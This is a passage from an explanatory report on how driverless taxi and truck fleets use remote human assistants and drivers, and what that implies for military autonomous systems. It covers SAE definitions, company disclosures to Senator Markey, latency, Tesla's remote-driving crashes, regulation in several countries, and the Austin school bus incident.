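# Human supervision and remote operation of autonomous vehicle fleets, and what it teaches about military systems

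## What it means to supervise a fleet from a distance

Remote fleet supervisors work from an office that may be hundreds of miles away, keeping vehicles moving that have no driver on board. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks use a small staff to supervise many vehicles. Armed forces do something that looks similar with aircraft, boats and weapons.

Most of the civilian work is routine. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical case. A driverless taxi reaches traffic cones that narrow two lanes to one, but some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so the software cannot determine with enough confidence which lane is open. The car slows, moves to the side of its lane if it can, and sends its sensor data to a person at a remote desk, who answers that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The software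 then checks this answer against the car's sensor data, looking at whether the sensors have a clear view of the left lane and whether anything is in it. If the answer fits, the car drives on; otherwise, it can ask again or stay where it is.

The person supervising never steers the vehicle. Much of the argument about this kind of work depends on that fact, and on how far it is true at each company.

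### The terms of the SAE standard

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, wrote this edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

SAE's definitions build on the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short. This is everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognizing what is on it, responding, planning maneuvers, and signaling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The operational design domain is the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as places,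 hours, weather and types of road. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. Another is a vehicle that works on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the fleets discussed here aim for Level 4. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues an alert. At Level 4, the ADS also handles what SAE calls the fallback, the response when something breaks or the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain, so nobody has to be ready to take over. The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* has a new short description of Level 4: automated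 driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these descriptions do not replace the full definitions, so contracts and rules that use the terms should take their wording from the body of the new edition.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling off the road satisfies this definition, but so can stopping in the current lane, depending on what has failed and where. A car stopped in a live lane may therefore have reached its minimal risk condition and still be in the way of an ambulance. SAE also describes a cruder backstop for events severe enough to disable the ADS itself, in which a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

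A remote human's role depends on whether the system is Level 3 or Level 4. A system that relies even occasionally on a remote human to perform the fallback is Level 3 by SAE's definition, whatever the company calls it. The level therefore depends on what a vehicle does when no help comes, which people often confuse with how often it asks for help. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which collects seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. This does not follow under SAE's definitions, because a car could ask a question every mile and still be Level 4 if it could always bring itself to a safe stop without an answer.

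Markey's staff make another, better-supported point. Several companies told them that a vehicle that cannot reach its remote staff in time will go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. This assumes that the vehicle can get there without guidance, and the automation level stated on a company's website is no evidence that it can. SAE says that the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended to build, and that no complete set of tests exists to verify it.

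### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

The incident at the cones was an example of remote assistance. SAE defines this as help in which a particular event prompts a remote human to give a driverless vehicle information or advice, so that it can continue its trip after meeting a situation the ADS cannot manage. The ADS does all of the driving throughout. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed. The assistant can also provide a new path around an obstruction or a revised goal.

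The term is fairly new. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists definitions for remote support among the main changes in that year's edition. The job itself is only now being formalized. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program, published voluntary guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, which it presents as a common baseline for the industry (AVSC, 2026).

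Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle in real time from somewhere else. The remote driver can overrule the ADS, and SAE does not count the activity as driving automation at all. One of its examples is a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that has broken down and parked itself, and that a remote driver then brings back to its yard. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, and the reasons for a limit of that kind belong with the question of what a company should let remote staff do. SAE avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently, and Miller's article bears this out. He introduces it as another name for the advice that Waymo's staff give, and some paragraphs later uses it for remote operators who can drive the cars of Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, two Chinese fleets.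 (That claim is second-hand.)

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote assistants do not continuously monitor cars on screens, though outsiders tend to imagine that they do. They respond when the automated driving system sends a request, and the system can use or reject their advice. SAE distinguishes monitoring from being receptive, as when a person hears a telephone ring without having been watching it. Waymo's assistants are receptive in this sense. The company's post, written by a former naval aviator, rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight for its whole duration. Miller prefers a comparison with air traffic control, but this seems to fail for the same reason, since controllers track the aircraft in their sector whether or not a pilot calls.

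A car sends a request for help when its software registers uncertainty. If the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty, the car sends no request, and staff who only answer requests will not see the mistake as it happens. Continuous monitoring could in principle catch it, but it would require many more people, who would have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens.

The remaining job, fleet dispatch and rider support, is closer to running a taxi company. SAE defines dispatching a vehicle as putting it into service by engaging its ADS. Staff also check that vehicles are fit to go out, authorize trips, handle breakdowns and passengers' requests, and deal with the police and emergency services. One employee may do several of these things and give remote assistance as well. SAE classifies functions rather than employees, which matters when comparing staffing figures.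 Waymo's count of remote assistance staff, for instance, includes an Event Response Team that coordinates with emergency responders and manages the aftermath of collisions.

### Supervisory control and the loop

SAE uses "supervise" only for a driver who watches over a Level 1 or Level 2 feature, such as adaptive cruise control, and corrects it, so by its definition nobody supervises a Level 4 car. An older, wider sense of the word suits fleets better and also covers military machines. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in 1978 in a study of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Signals through water are slow and carry little data, so a person at the surface who tried to guide an arm directly would be reacting to old pictures. Their solution was supervisory control, in which the human sets goals, watches and intervenes,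 while a computer at the far end handles continuous control using its own sensors.

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels for dividing decisions between human and computer. Near the bottom, the computer only offers options. In the middle, it picks an action and carries it out if the human approves or, one level higher, unless the human objects in time. At the top, it decides for itself what to do and need not inform anyone. Waymo's arrangement has no obvious place on this scale, because the human makes a suggestion and the machine decides whether to act on it.

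Public debate mostly uses coarser categories. A human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a human decision before it acts, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if it acts and no human can step in. These categories describe a person's formal role but leave out what the person can see and change, which is what matters in practice.

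The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, has examined a case in which human involvement did not prevent an error. As Markey's office summarizes the findings, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The assistant advised the car before it moved, but it is unclear how good or current the assistant's view was. Markey's staff wonder whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture, but offer no evidence that it did. The software can reject advice, but that did not prevent the error either. One incident cannot show how often that safeguard fails. There is still a general reason to be cautious about it, because a car requests help when its own perception has not settled the question, and so it has the least to check an answer against when it needs one.

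A Tesla employee who watches a robotaxi in Austin is an example of someone "on the loop". Miller reports, again at second hand, that Tesla's remote staff monitor the fleet there and intervene when cars get stuck. Under the limit that Tesla described to Markey's office, an employee who notices a hazard in front of a car doing 40 mph could not steer around it. The employee might or might not have a button that orders the car to stop, and "on the loop" describes both cases equally well.

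SAE's port truck shows the opposite problem. Suppose it makes its run with nobody watching it or able to interrupt it. It is then out of the loop by the usual definition, but people still control it, almost entirely through decisions made before it departs. They have decided which roads it may use, that it may not run after dark, what it does when a sensor fails, and whether it was fit to leave the port that morning.

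### The fleets, and their military counterparts

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles in the fleet. Waymo was expanding, so its fleet in late 2026 is probably larger. Other operators include Apollo Go, Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and driverless truck companies such as Aurora. Fleet size is a poor guide to how much work the remote staff do. How often they intervene would be a better one, but all seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora, refused to disclose it.

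The military jobs vary at least as much as the civilian ones. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station, so flying it is closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. Uncrewed boats range from craft that an operator steers by video to vessels that follow a planned route on their own. In a drone swarm, one person gives a task to a group of aircraft, and software divides it among them. Automatic air defense systems such as Patriot can detect, select and engage incoming missiles faster than a crew could decide on each shot, while the crew watches and can stop them. Armed forces have long called many of these machines "unmanned", a word that SAE discourages for road vehicles because it can mean either a vehicle that a distant human drives or one that drives itself.

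The minimal risk condition determines how much a remote assistant can safely leave undone. If the assistant answers late or the link drops, the car stops, and in most places that is tolerable. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a boat that stops near an enemy becomes a target, and an air defense battery that waits for advice may let the missile through. An enemy may also try to cut the link. The question is therefore which of the road fleets' practices for staffing, training, answering requests and handling failures still work when stopping is not safe.

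## Deciding what the remote human may do

Before a company staffs a remote desk, it has to decide how much control the operator will have over a vehicle. Aurora gives its remote specialists very little. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), they send a driverless truck information or advice, and the truck has no function that would let anyone steer, brake or accelerate it remotely. Tesla, by contrast, lets its remote staff drive. This choice determines much of what a company needs afterwards, from the quality of its data link to its insurance.

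Interiano, an Aurora executive, was answering questions that Senator Markey of Massachusetts sent to the seven companies on February 3, 2026. The companies replied between February 17 and March 26. Lawyers and government-relations staff signed six of the seven letters. The letters mostly describe how the companies intend their systems to behave, but they are fairly specific about what a remote employee can and cannot do.

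### From answering a question to driving

The least authority a remote human can have is to answer the vehicle's questions. Some requests to Waymo's staff are as simple as checking whether a car is empty or clean. The link has to carry pictures to the human and a few bytes back, and several seconds of delay do no harm as long as the vehicle can manage without the answer. The vehicle then checks the answer against its sensor data, as in the traffic cone example.

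Approving a plan gives the human more power. May Mobility's vehicles propose driving choices that may take them outside their pre-approved behavior, and an agent approves one or suggests another. The vehicle can physically carry out the plan because its software generated it, but the agent gives it permission to do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as cross a line on the road. The vehicle can keep checking for collisions, but those checks may not catch a mistake about whether a rule applies, like the wrong answer about the school bus, because the lane ahead may be physically clear.

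A human who proposes a path has to judge gaps and widths from camera images. Motional's agents can, for example, suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. The images are out of date by the time the car moves, so the ADS has to check the whole path against current sensor data and wait if something has changed. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it.

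The need for such help can shrink as the software improves. In 2022, according to Motional, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. Better lane changing and avoidance have brought that down to about 6%. (This is a share of all interactions, and Motional gives no totals, so the number of requests may have fallen by more or less than that.)

A discrete command orders one bounded action. Tesla's staff can nudge a car forward or backward over a short distance, change its destination, lock or unlock its doors, and reboot its systems. If the link fails during a nudge, the car can finish or stop by itself, provided the car enforces the speed and distance limits rather than relying on the operator's interface. A reboot needs more thought because it may interrupt the software that checks those limits.

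Waymo has a tool at this level for moving a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained employee in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. The classification seems defensible, since the employee doesn't steer continuously or control the speed, but the prompt is hard to call advice because a person decides that the car will move and where to.

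Remote driving depends most on the link, because the operator needs continuous video and the car needs continuous commands. A frozen picture is immediately dangerous, so the car must detect a bad connection and stop. Even with a better link, the ADS may block the remote driver. Staff usually take over because the ADS will not proceed, and if it keeps its full ability to reject commands, it may reject theirs for the same reason. The company can relax that ability so that the car can move, but this removes the protection that makes bad advice tolerable.

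Tesla describes a "safety envelope" around direct control. The operator can begin only from a standstill, the car limits speed and acceleration, and it checks the connection and its own systems before it accepts a command. Tesla presents these as examples, so there may be other safeguards, but the examples don't include stopping for obstacles.

Authority can also differ between employees of the same company. Waymo gives each employee's account only the tools that the employee has passed a certification test for, and staff cannot access the systems that enforce this. It reserves the 2 mph tool for its Event Response Team. Other operators could copy this arrangement cheaply, and it lets a new assistant start with simple questions while still learning to judge paths.

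### The seven answers compared

The table combines the letters with one-way latency figures that several companies later sent to Markey's office. These figures cover only the time information spends in transit.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving | Reported latency | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; prompt a stopped car off a highway lane at 2 mph (unused outside training as of February 2026) | No | Median 150 ms from US centers, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines |
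| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No | Not given | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | No | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Las Vegas |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No | 200 ms | United States |
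| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | No | Worst case 333 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, issue discrete commands | Yes: takeover at 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto |

Job titles are a poor guide to what a remote human may do. Motional wrote that it does not use "remote assistance operators", Markey's term, but described "remote vehicle assistance" agents who do much the same work. Zoox calls its staff TeleGuidance tacticians. Tesla uses Markey's term for its remote operators, and they are the only people in the table who can drive the vehicle.

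Tesla says its remote operators take direct control of a car only after every other intervention has failed. It also says they watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. This conflicts with a second-hand report in Miller's article that Tesla's remote staff monitor the fleet, unless other employees do the monitoring, which an outsider cannot easily check.

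The companies that only advise their vehicles remotely rely on a voluntary industry document, the AVSC's *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), to distinguish assistance from driving. According to Interiano's summary, the document makes the same distinction as SAE and gives guidance on training and on how to respond to the event that prompted a request. Aurora states that it conforms to the document.

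Waymo went further and had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its program against the document in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance center, where they examined, among other things, whether the work was assistance or driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the document, which is better evidence than a company's own word. How reliably the cars refuse a bad suggestion is a separate question, and Waymo says it tests this itself with every software release.

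### What a delay costs

In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 meters at 10 mph and 4.7 meters at 35 mph. Remote driving involves delay in both directions, because the video has to arrive before the driver can react and the command then has to travel back. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds, presumably because video contains much more data than a short instruction. Motional does not drive its cars remotely, but with that delay a car at 10 mph would travel 1.7 meters, not counting the driver's reaction time, which might add another second.

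Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, put 28 people in a driving simulator and varied the delay. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. A delay that fluctuated did not consistently do so, which is a little surprising, but it would be unwise to treat either result from such a small simulator study as a threshold. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that people operating a mechanical arm under a long delay stopped trying to control it continuously and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made another. Tesla's nudge command builds this way of working into the system.

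Markey's office uses the 300-millisecond figure from the 2019 experiment to argue that the companies' latencies expose serious risks. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but still suggests that May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds may be too slow for useful guidance.

For companies that only advise, the argument misidentifies the danger. Waymo's average time from request to answer, including the time a person takes to look and decide, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a pedestrian can walk seven meters in that time, so the scene may have changed a good deal whether the network took 150 milliseconds or 500. The protection has to come from the vehicle's check at the moment it acts, and a faster link will not make up for a weak check.

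Latency matters far more for Tesla, which gave Markey no figure for it. Even an average would not have been enough, because May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual delay, and half of Waymo's transmissions are slower than the medians it reported. A company that permits remote driving needs to account for these slower transmissions when it sets a speed limit, and the car has to cut off remote driving when the delay exceeds what that limit assumes.

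### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) include several crashes that happened while a remote employee was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) raised the count to five in October, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays details of the two new crashes.

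| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | ADS would not go forward | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Safety monitor asked for help with navigation | Temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Stopped on a dead-end residential road | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
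| August 2026, Austin | Alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

The count was still five in the federal data through September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

All five crashes happened within Tesla's 10 mph limit, which kept the damage small but did not prevent the collisions. The three crashes since May caused only property damage. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the safety monitor in the car had minor injuries in the first of the five. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that a monitor was also aboard in the January crash, so in two of the five cases a Tesla employee inside the car did not prevent the collision either.

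Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data consist of crash reports, which would not include a takeover that went well. Tesla withholds the number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of them end in a collision. Electrek also reads the Houston crash, which happened in a local fleet of three cars about a month after launch, as a sign of how often the cars need rescuing, but one crash is weak evidence of that.

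Motorhead compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, which have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021. None describes a remote operator who was driving at the time, which supports the two companies' account that they don't let their remote staff drive. It does not rule out that bad advice from those staff contributed to some of the crashes.

The speeds are more informative than the count. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 5 centimeters in 300 milliseconds, so delay probably did not cause the collision in Dallas unless the link was far slower than that. It seems more likely that the operator could not judge the gap. The stump in Houston was hidden. A faster connection would have done little in either case, but a close-range view around the bumpers, or an automatic stop that the operator could not override, might have helped with the SUV and the dumpster. At 8 or 9 mph, a car travels more than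 a meter during the same delay, which may have contributed to the two early crashes.

These were difficult places to drive. Staff take over where the software has already failed to find a way through, and those places tend to be tight. Comparing the results with ordinary human driving would therefore be unfair to the operators, but it is reasonable to ask whether a person watching a screen is the right choice for such places.

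### A stranded car or a remote driver

The serious weakness of advice is that the car may not be able to use it. When Motional cannot resolve a situation remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send field staff. That can take a long time, and the car may block the street in the meantime. Tesla justifies remote driving by saying that it lets the company move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field representative.

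Waymo's 2 mph tool partly supports this argument, because Waymo would not need the tool if advice were always enough. On a fast road, a stationary car is a hazard, and so is an employee who walks out to it.

However, remote driving makes the human and the link safety-critical in a way that advice does not, because a distracted remote driver can hit something, whereas a distracted assistant delays the car. Interiano also argues that an intruder cannot use remote control of a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator if the truck has no such control. A company that builds one has to protect it in every vehicle all the time, even if staff use it once a month. Tesla requires hardware-based authentication and encrypts its connections, which reduces this risk but adds some complexity. Aurora's trucks avoid the risk, although they could still receive a false suggestion.

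How far the car has to go also matters. It might need to travel 15 meters to move from a lane to the shoulder, which takes about 17 seconds at 2 mph and 3 or 4 seconds at 10 mph. The higher speed saves about 13 seconds, but a collision would have 25 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Over a few hundred meters, the higher speed saves minutes, and the case for 10 mph is stronger. None of the five Tesla crashes, as Electrek and UA.News describe them, involved a car stranded in fast traffic, where the case for driving it out is strongest.

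For most road fleets, it seems sensible to let the remote human advise the vehicle in ordinary work and command a short, slow movement to clear a lane, with the vehicle's obstacle detection left on. In the remaining cases, someone has to go to the vehicle. Aurora does not allow even the movement command, so it relies more on its trucks being able to pull safely off the freeway without help, which it says is a design requirement.

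### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Waymo is the only one of the seven that uses remote staff outside the United States, a practice it disclosed at a Senate hearing in February 2026. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, through contractors whom Waymo supervises.

Markey's office calls the practice risky for several reasons. Distance makes communication slower and less reliable. Foreign laws may apply instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. The assistants also hold Philippine driver's licenses, so they have not passed an American test on the rules of the road.

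Waymo says that network distance affects latency much more than physical distance does. Its two American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency to the cars. Markey's staff reply that Waymo's own latency figure is two-thirds higher from abroad, and physics partly supports them. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the roughly 11,000 kilometers between California and the Philippines add at least 55 milliseconds each way, more than half of the reported difference. But the whole difference is a tenth of a second, in an exchange that takes seconds while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo accurately compares its delays to the blink of an eye, though delays that long would be a concern if its staff were steering.

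The objection about licenses is stronger, because advice often depends on local rules. Waymo says that its overseas staff learn those rules, have clean driving records, pass drug tests and an English test, and retrain every six months. Staff in the United States handle the complex emergency work. A license is only an indirect measure of what an assistant needs to know. Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability, and Markey's office treats this as markedly different from Waymo's policy. Motional's practice should be acceptable, and if it is, the requirement should be knowledge of the rules, which a regulator could test directly, whether the assistant works abroad or in the United States.

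Waymo answered the objection about jurisdiction with a list of security measures. Staff may not bring personal devices onto the operations floor, connections are encrypted, and the software restricts each account to certified tasks. Waymo did not explain which country's law would govern a data breach or a foreign government's request for records. The jurisdiction objection seems the strongest, and it would apply equally if the staff were perfectly trained and their connections had no latency.

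Overseas staff also help protect against outages, a benefit that usually goes unmentioned in the dispute. If one center goes down, Waymo can shift its work to another, and distant sites are less likely to fail together. Waymo also has two centers in different American states, which provide much of the same protection.

### Who is responsible in law

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as Markey's office complains. Zoox is a partial exception. NHTSA gave it an exemption to demonstrate its purpose-built vehicles, and Zoox says the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

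California regulates remote operators through permits. Section 227.38(f) of the motor vehicle department's rules, which Zoox cites, requires a company testing driverless vehicles to train its remote operators and to certify that each has finished the training and holds the right class of license. Nuro adds that the department reviews its California-based assistants and includes them on the company's permits. The original rules used "remote operator" both for people who could drive the vehicle and for people who could not. In April 2025 the department proposed a revision that treats remote drivers and remote assistants separately, so a company should rely on the current text for its duties rather than on an older permit.

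None of this settles who pays after a crash. A company that only advises can argue that its ADS was driving throughout, in which case it answers for its product and its employee's advice. With remote driving, there is also a human driver to consider. Tesla's reports show how unclear the records can be. Tesla listed the operator as remote in three of the five crashes but, according to Motorhead, reported the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five. An injured person, an insurer and a regulator would each need to know, to the second, whether the ADS or the remote operator was in control.

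Germany's road traffic law has defined the role since 2021. An autonomous vehicle must have a "technical supervision", which the law defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers it proposes. When a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a maneuver and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a different maneuver, the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. In effect, plan approval with a vehicle veto is the normal arrangement under German law. The vehicle's owner must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties, must insure the supervisor, and is liable for damage regardless of fault. Remote driving comes under a separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial.

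The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives an organization, the licensed operator, general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody aboard who is responsible for driving. Another body, the authorized self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, though one company may hold both roles. Under a 2018 act, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The government scheduled permits for pilot passenger services for spring 2026 and the rest of the system for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the licensed operator's role exists in law but not yet in practice in late 2026, and the detailed duties of its remote staff depend on future regulations.

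## Answering a single request for help

Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its software resolves the "vast majority" of the requests its cars send to remote staff before anyone answers, presumably because the obstruction moves or the car gets a better view while it waits. In the remaining cases, the remote assistant's answer matters, and the assistant has only a few seconds to understand a street they had not been watching.

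### From the trigger to the log

A request starts with a trigger, a term AVSC (2023) uses for circumstances beyond what the automated driving system is designed to handle. Waymo's cars may also request help when the software could confidently proceed, because the company wants the extra check. Motional's cars come to a safe stop before requesting help, so most of its sessions involve a car that is stationary or moving very slowly. Because these practices differ, a raw count of requests would be a poor way to compare the companies' software.

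Waymo's software passes the request to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of question. Free assistants wait in a common pool and return to it after each answer, so they rarely know anything about the car beforehand. If an assistant logs out, the software reassigns the task. Zoox also tracks how busy its staff are across several centers. When demand rises, it can move sessions to another center, bring in more staff or cut the number of robotaxis in service, though only the last reduces the number of questions.

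According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras, and sees a 3D drawing of what the software has detected around the car. The drawing helps the assistant understand the software's problem but is less useful for checking the software's work, because an object that the software has misread will probably be wrong in the drawing too. Motional gives its agents the exterior camera and sensor feeds but no picture or sound from the cabin. Zoox's staff receive what the ADS detects, including sound, and its planned next action. Knowing the planned action seems especially valuable because the assistant can then see what an answer will cause.

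Waymo's cars usually send questions that have short answers, and in harder cases the assistant can propose a path. In one example from Waymo, an assistant's guidance helped a car on a narrow, blocked street make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which the software normally avoids. Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the question. Approving a plan is quicker than devising one, but it is also easier to approve a plan without checking it carefully. This is the automation bias that has troubled military crews.

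The car then checks the answer and acts on it, waits, or stays where it is. If a Waymo car cannot get going again, the company sends roadside staff to retrieve it by hand.

Waymo logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and it links the recording to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds each proposal to the vehicle's log and also records its assistants' screens. The screen recording is probably the most useful of these records after an error, because a log that holds only the answer cannot show whether the assistant could see the scene clearly. Motional can use paths that its agents have reviewed as training data, so an unnoticed mistake could affect its software after the session ends.

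### Joining a scene that has already begun

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, gave the standard definition of situation awareness: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. A driver builds this awareness over the whole trip, but a remote assistant starts with none and has to build it from a screen while the car waits.

One experiment comes close to measuring how long a remote assistant needs to understand a traffic scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of highway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars they remembered on a view from above and judged how fast each was moving. Their placement of the cars improved with longer clips but leveled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while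 their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants used an ordinary monitor, as remote assistants do, but highway traffic is more orderly than a street with cones and pedestrians.

Average times also hide a wide spread. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from the automation when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They were sitting in the car and had to take hold of the controls, so the figures do not transfer directly to remote assistants. Still, Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" could easily include some answers that take much longer and some given before the assistant has understood the scene.

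Training may not remove the difficulty. Europe's Rail's *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026) describes a program that taught people to drive trains remotely. The trainees learned the basic skills quickly but continued to have trouble with situational awareness, estimating distances and braking to a target. The trainers suggested either more focused training or better equipment. Driving a train remotely is harder than answering a car's request for help, but an assistant who proposes a path also has to judge distances on a screen.

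Companies can reduce the problem by asking remote assistants narrower questions. Someone deciding whether a lane is closed does not need to know the speed of every car in view. However, a narrow question focuses the assistant on one part of the picture, so they may miss a child or a police officer in another. Rewinding the video helps, but replaying the previous ten seconds at normal speed delays the answer by ten seconds.

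The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She noted that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly lacks that feel and can make only crude decisions until he catches up. She also noted that skills fade when people rarely use them, and that automation takes away the ordinary cases they would have practiced on. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

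This applies to remote fleets, but unevenly. Waymo's requests per mile have fallen, yet an assistant who serves thousands of cars from a common pool still gets plenty of practice at common questions. Skills for rare events will probably fade more. Waymo's 2 mph tool, which staff had used only in training, is an extreme case. Practice also teaches little without feedback. When the car resolves the situation before the assistant's answer arrives, the assistant may never find out whether the answer was right.

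### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. The weather was clear and the road dry. A Waymo car with nobody aboard was coming the other way. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

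The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the eastbound lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

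The assistant was an employee at an American center, not a contractor in the Philippines, so distance and foreign licensing did not contribute to the error. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the bus and the Waymo car were stationary and even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown the same lights and stop arms. The assistant did not need to know Texas traffic law either, because the question was only about what was visible.

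The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. It is unclear which question the assistant was answering with "No". The assistant may also have inferred from other drivers passing the bus that it was not loading. Both explanations are guesses. Waymo told KXAN, a local television station, that it was running tests with school buses to better understand their lighting patterns, which suggests that the company thought the signals themselves might be hard to read.

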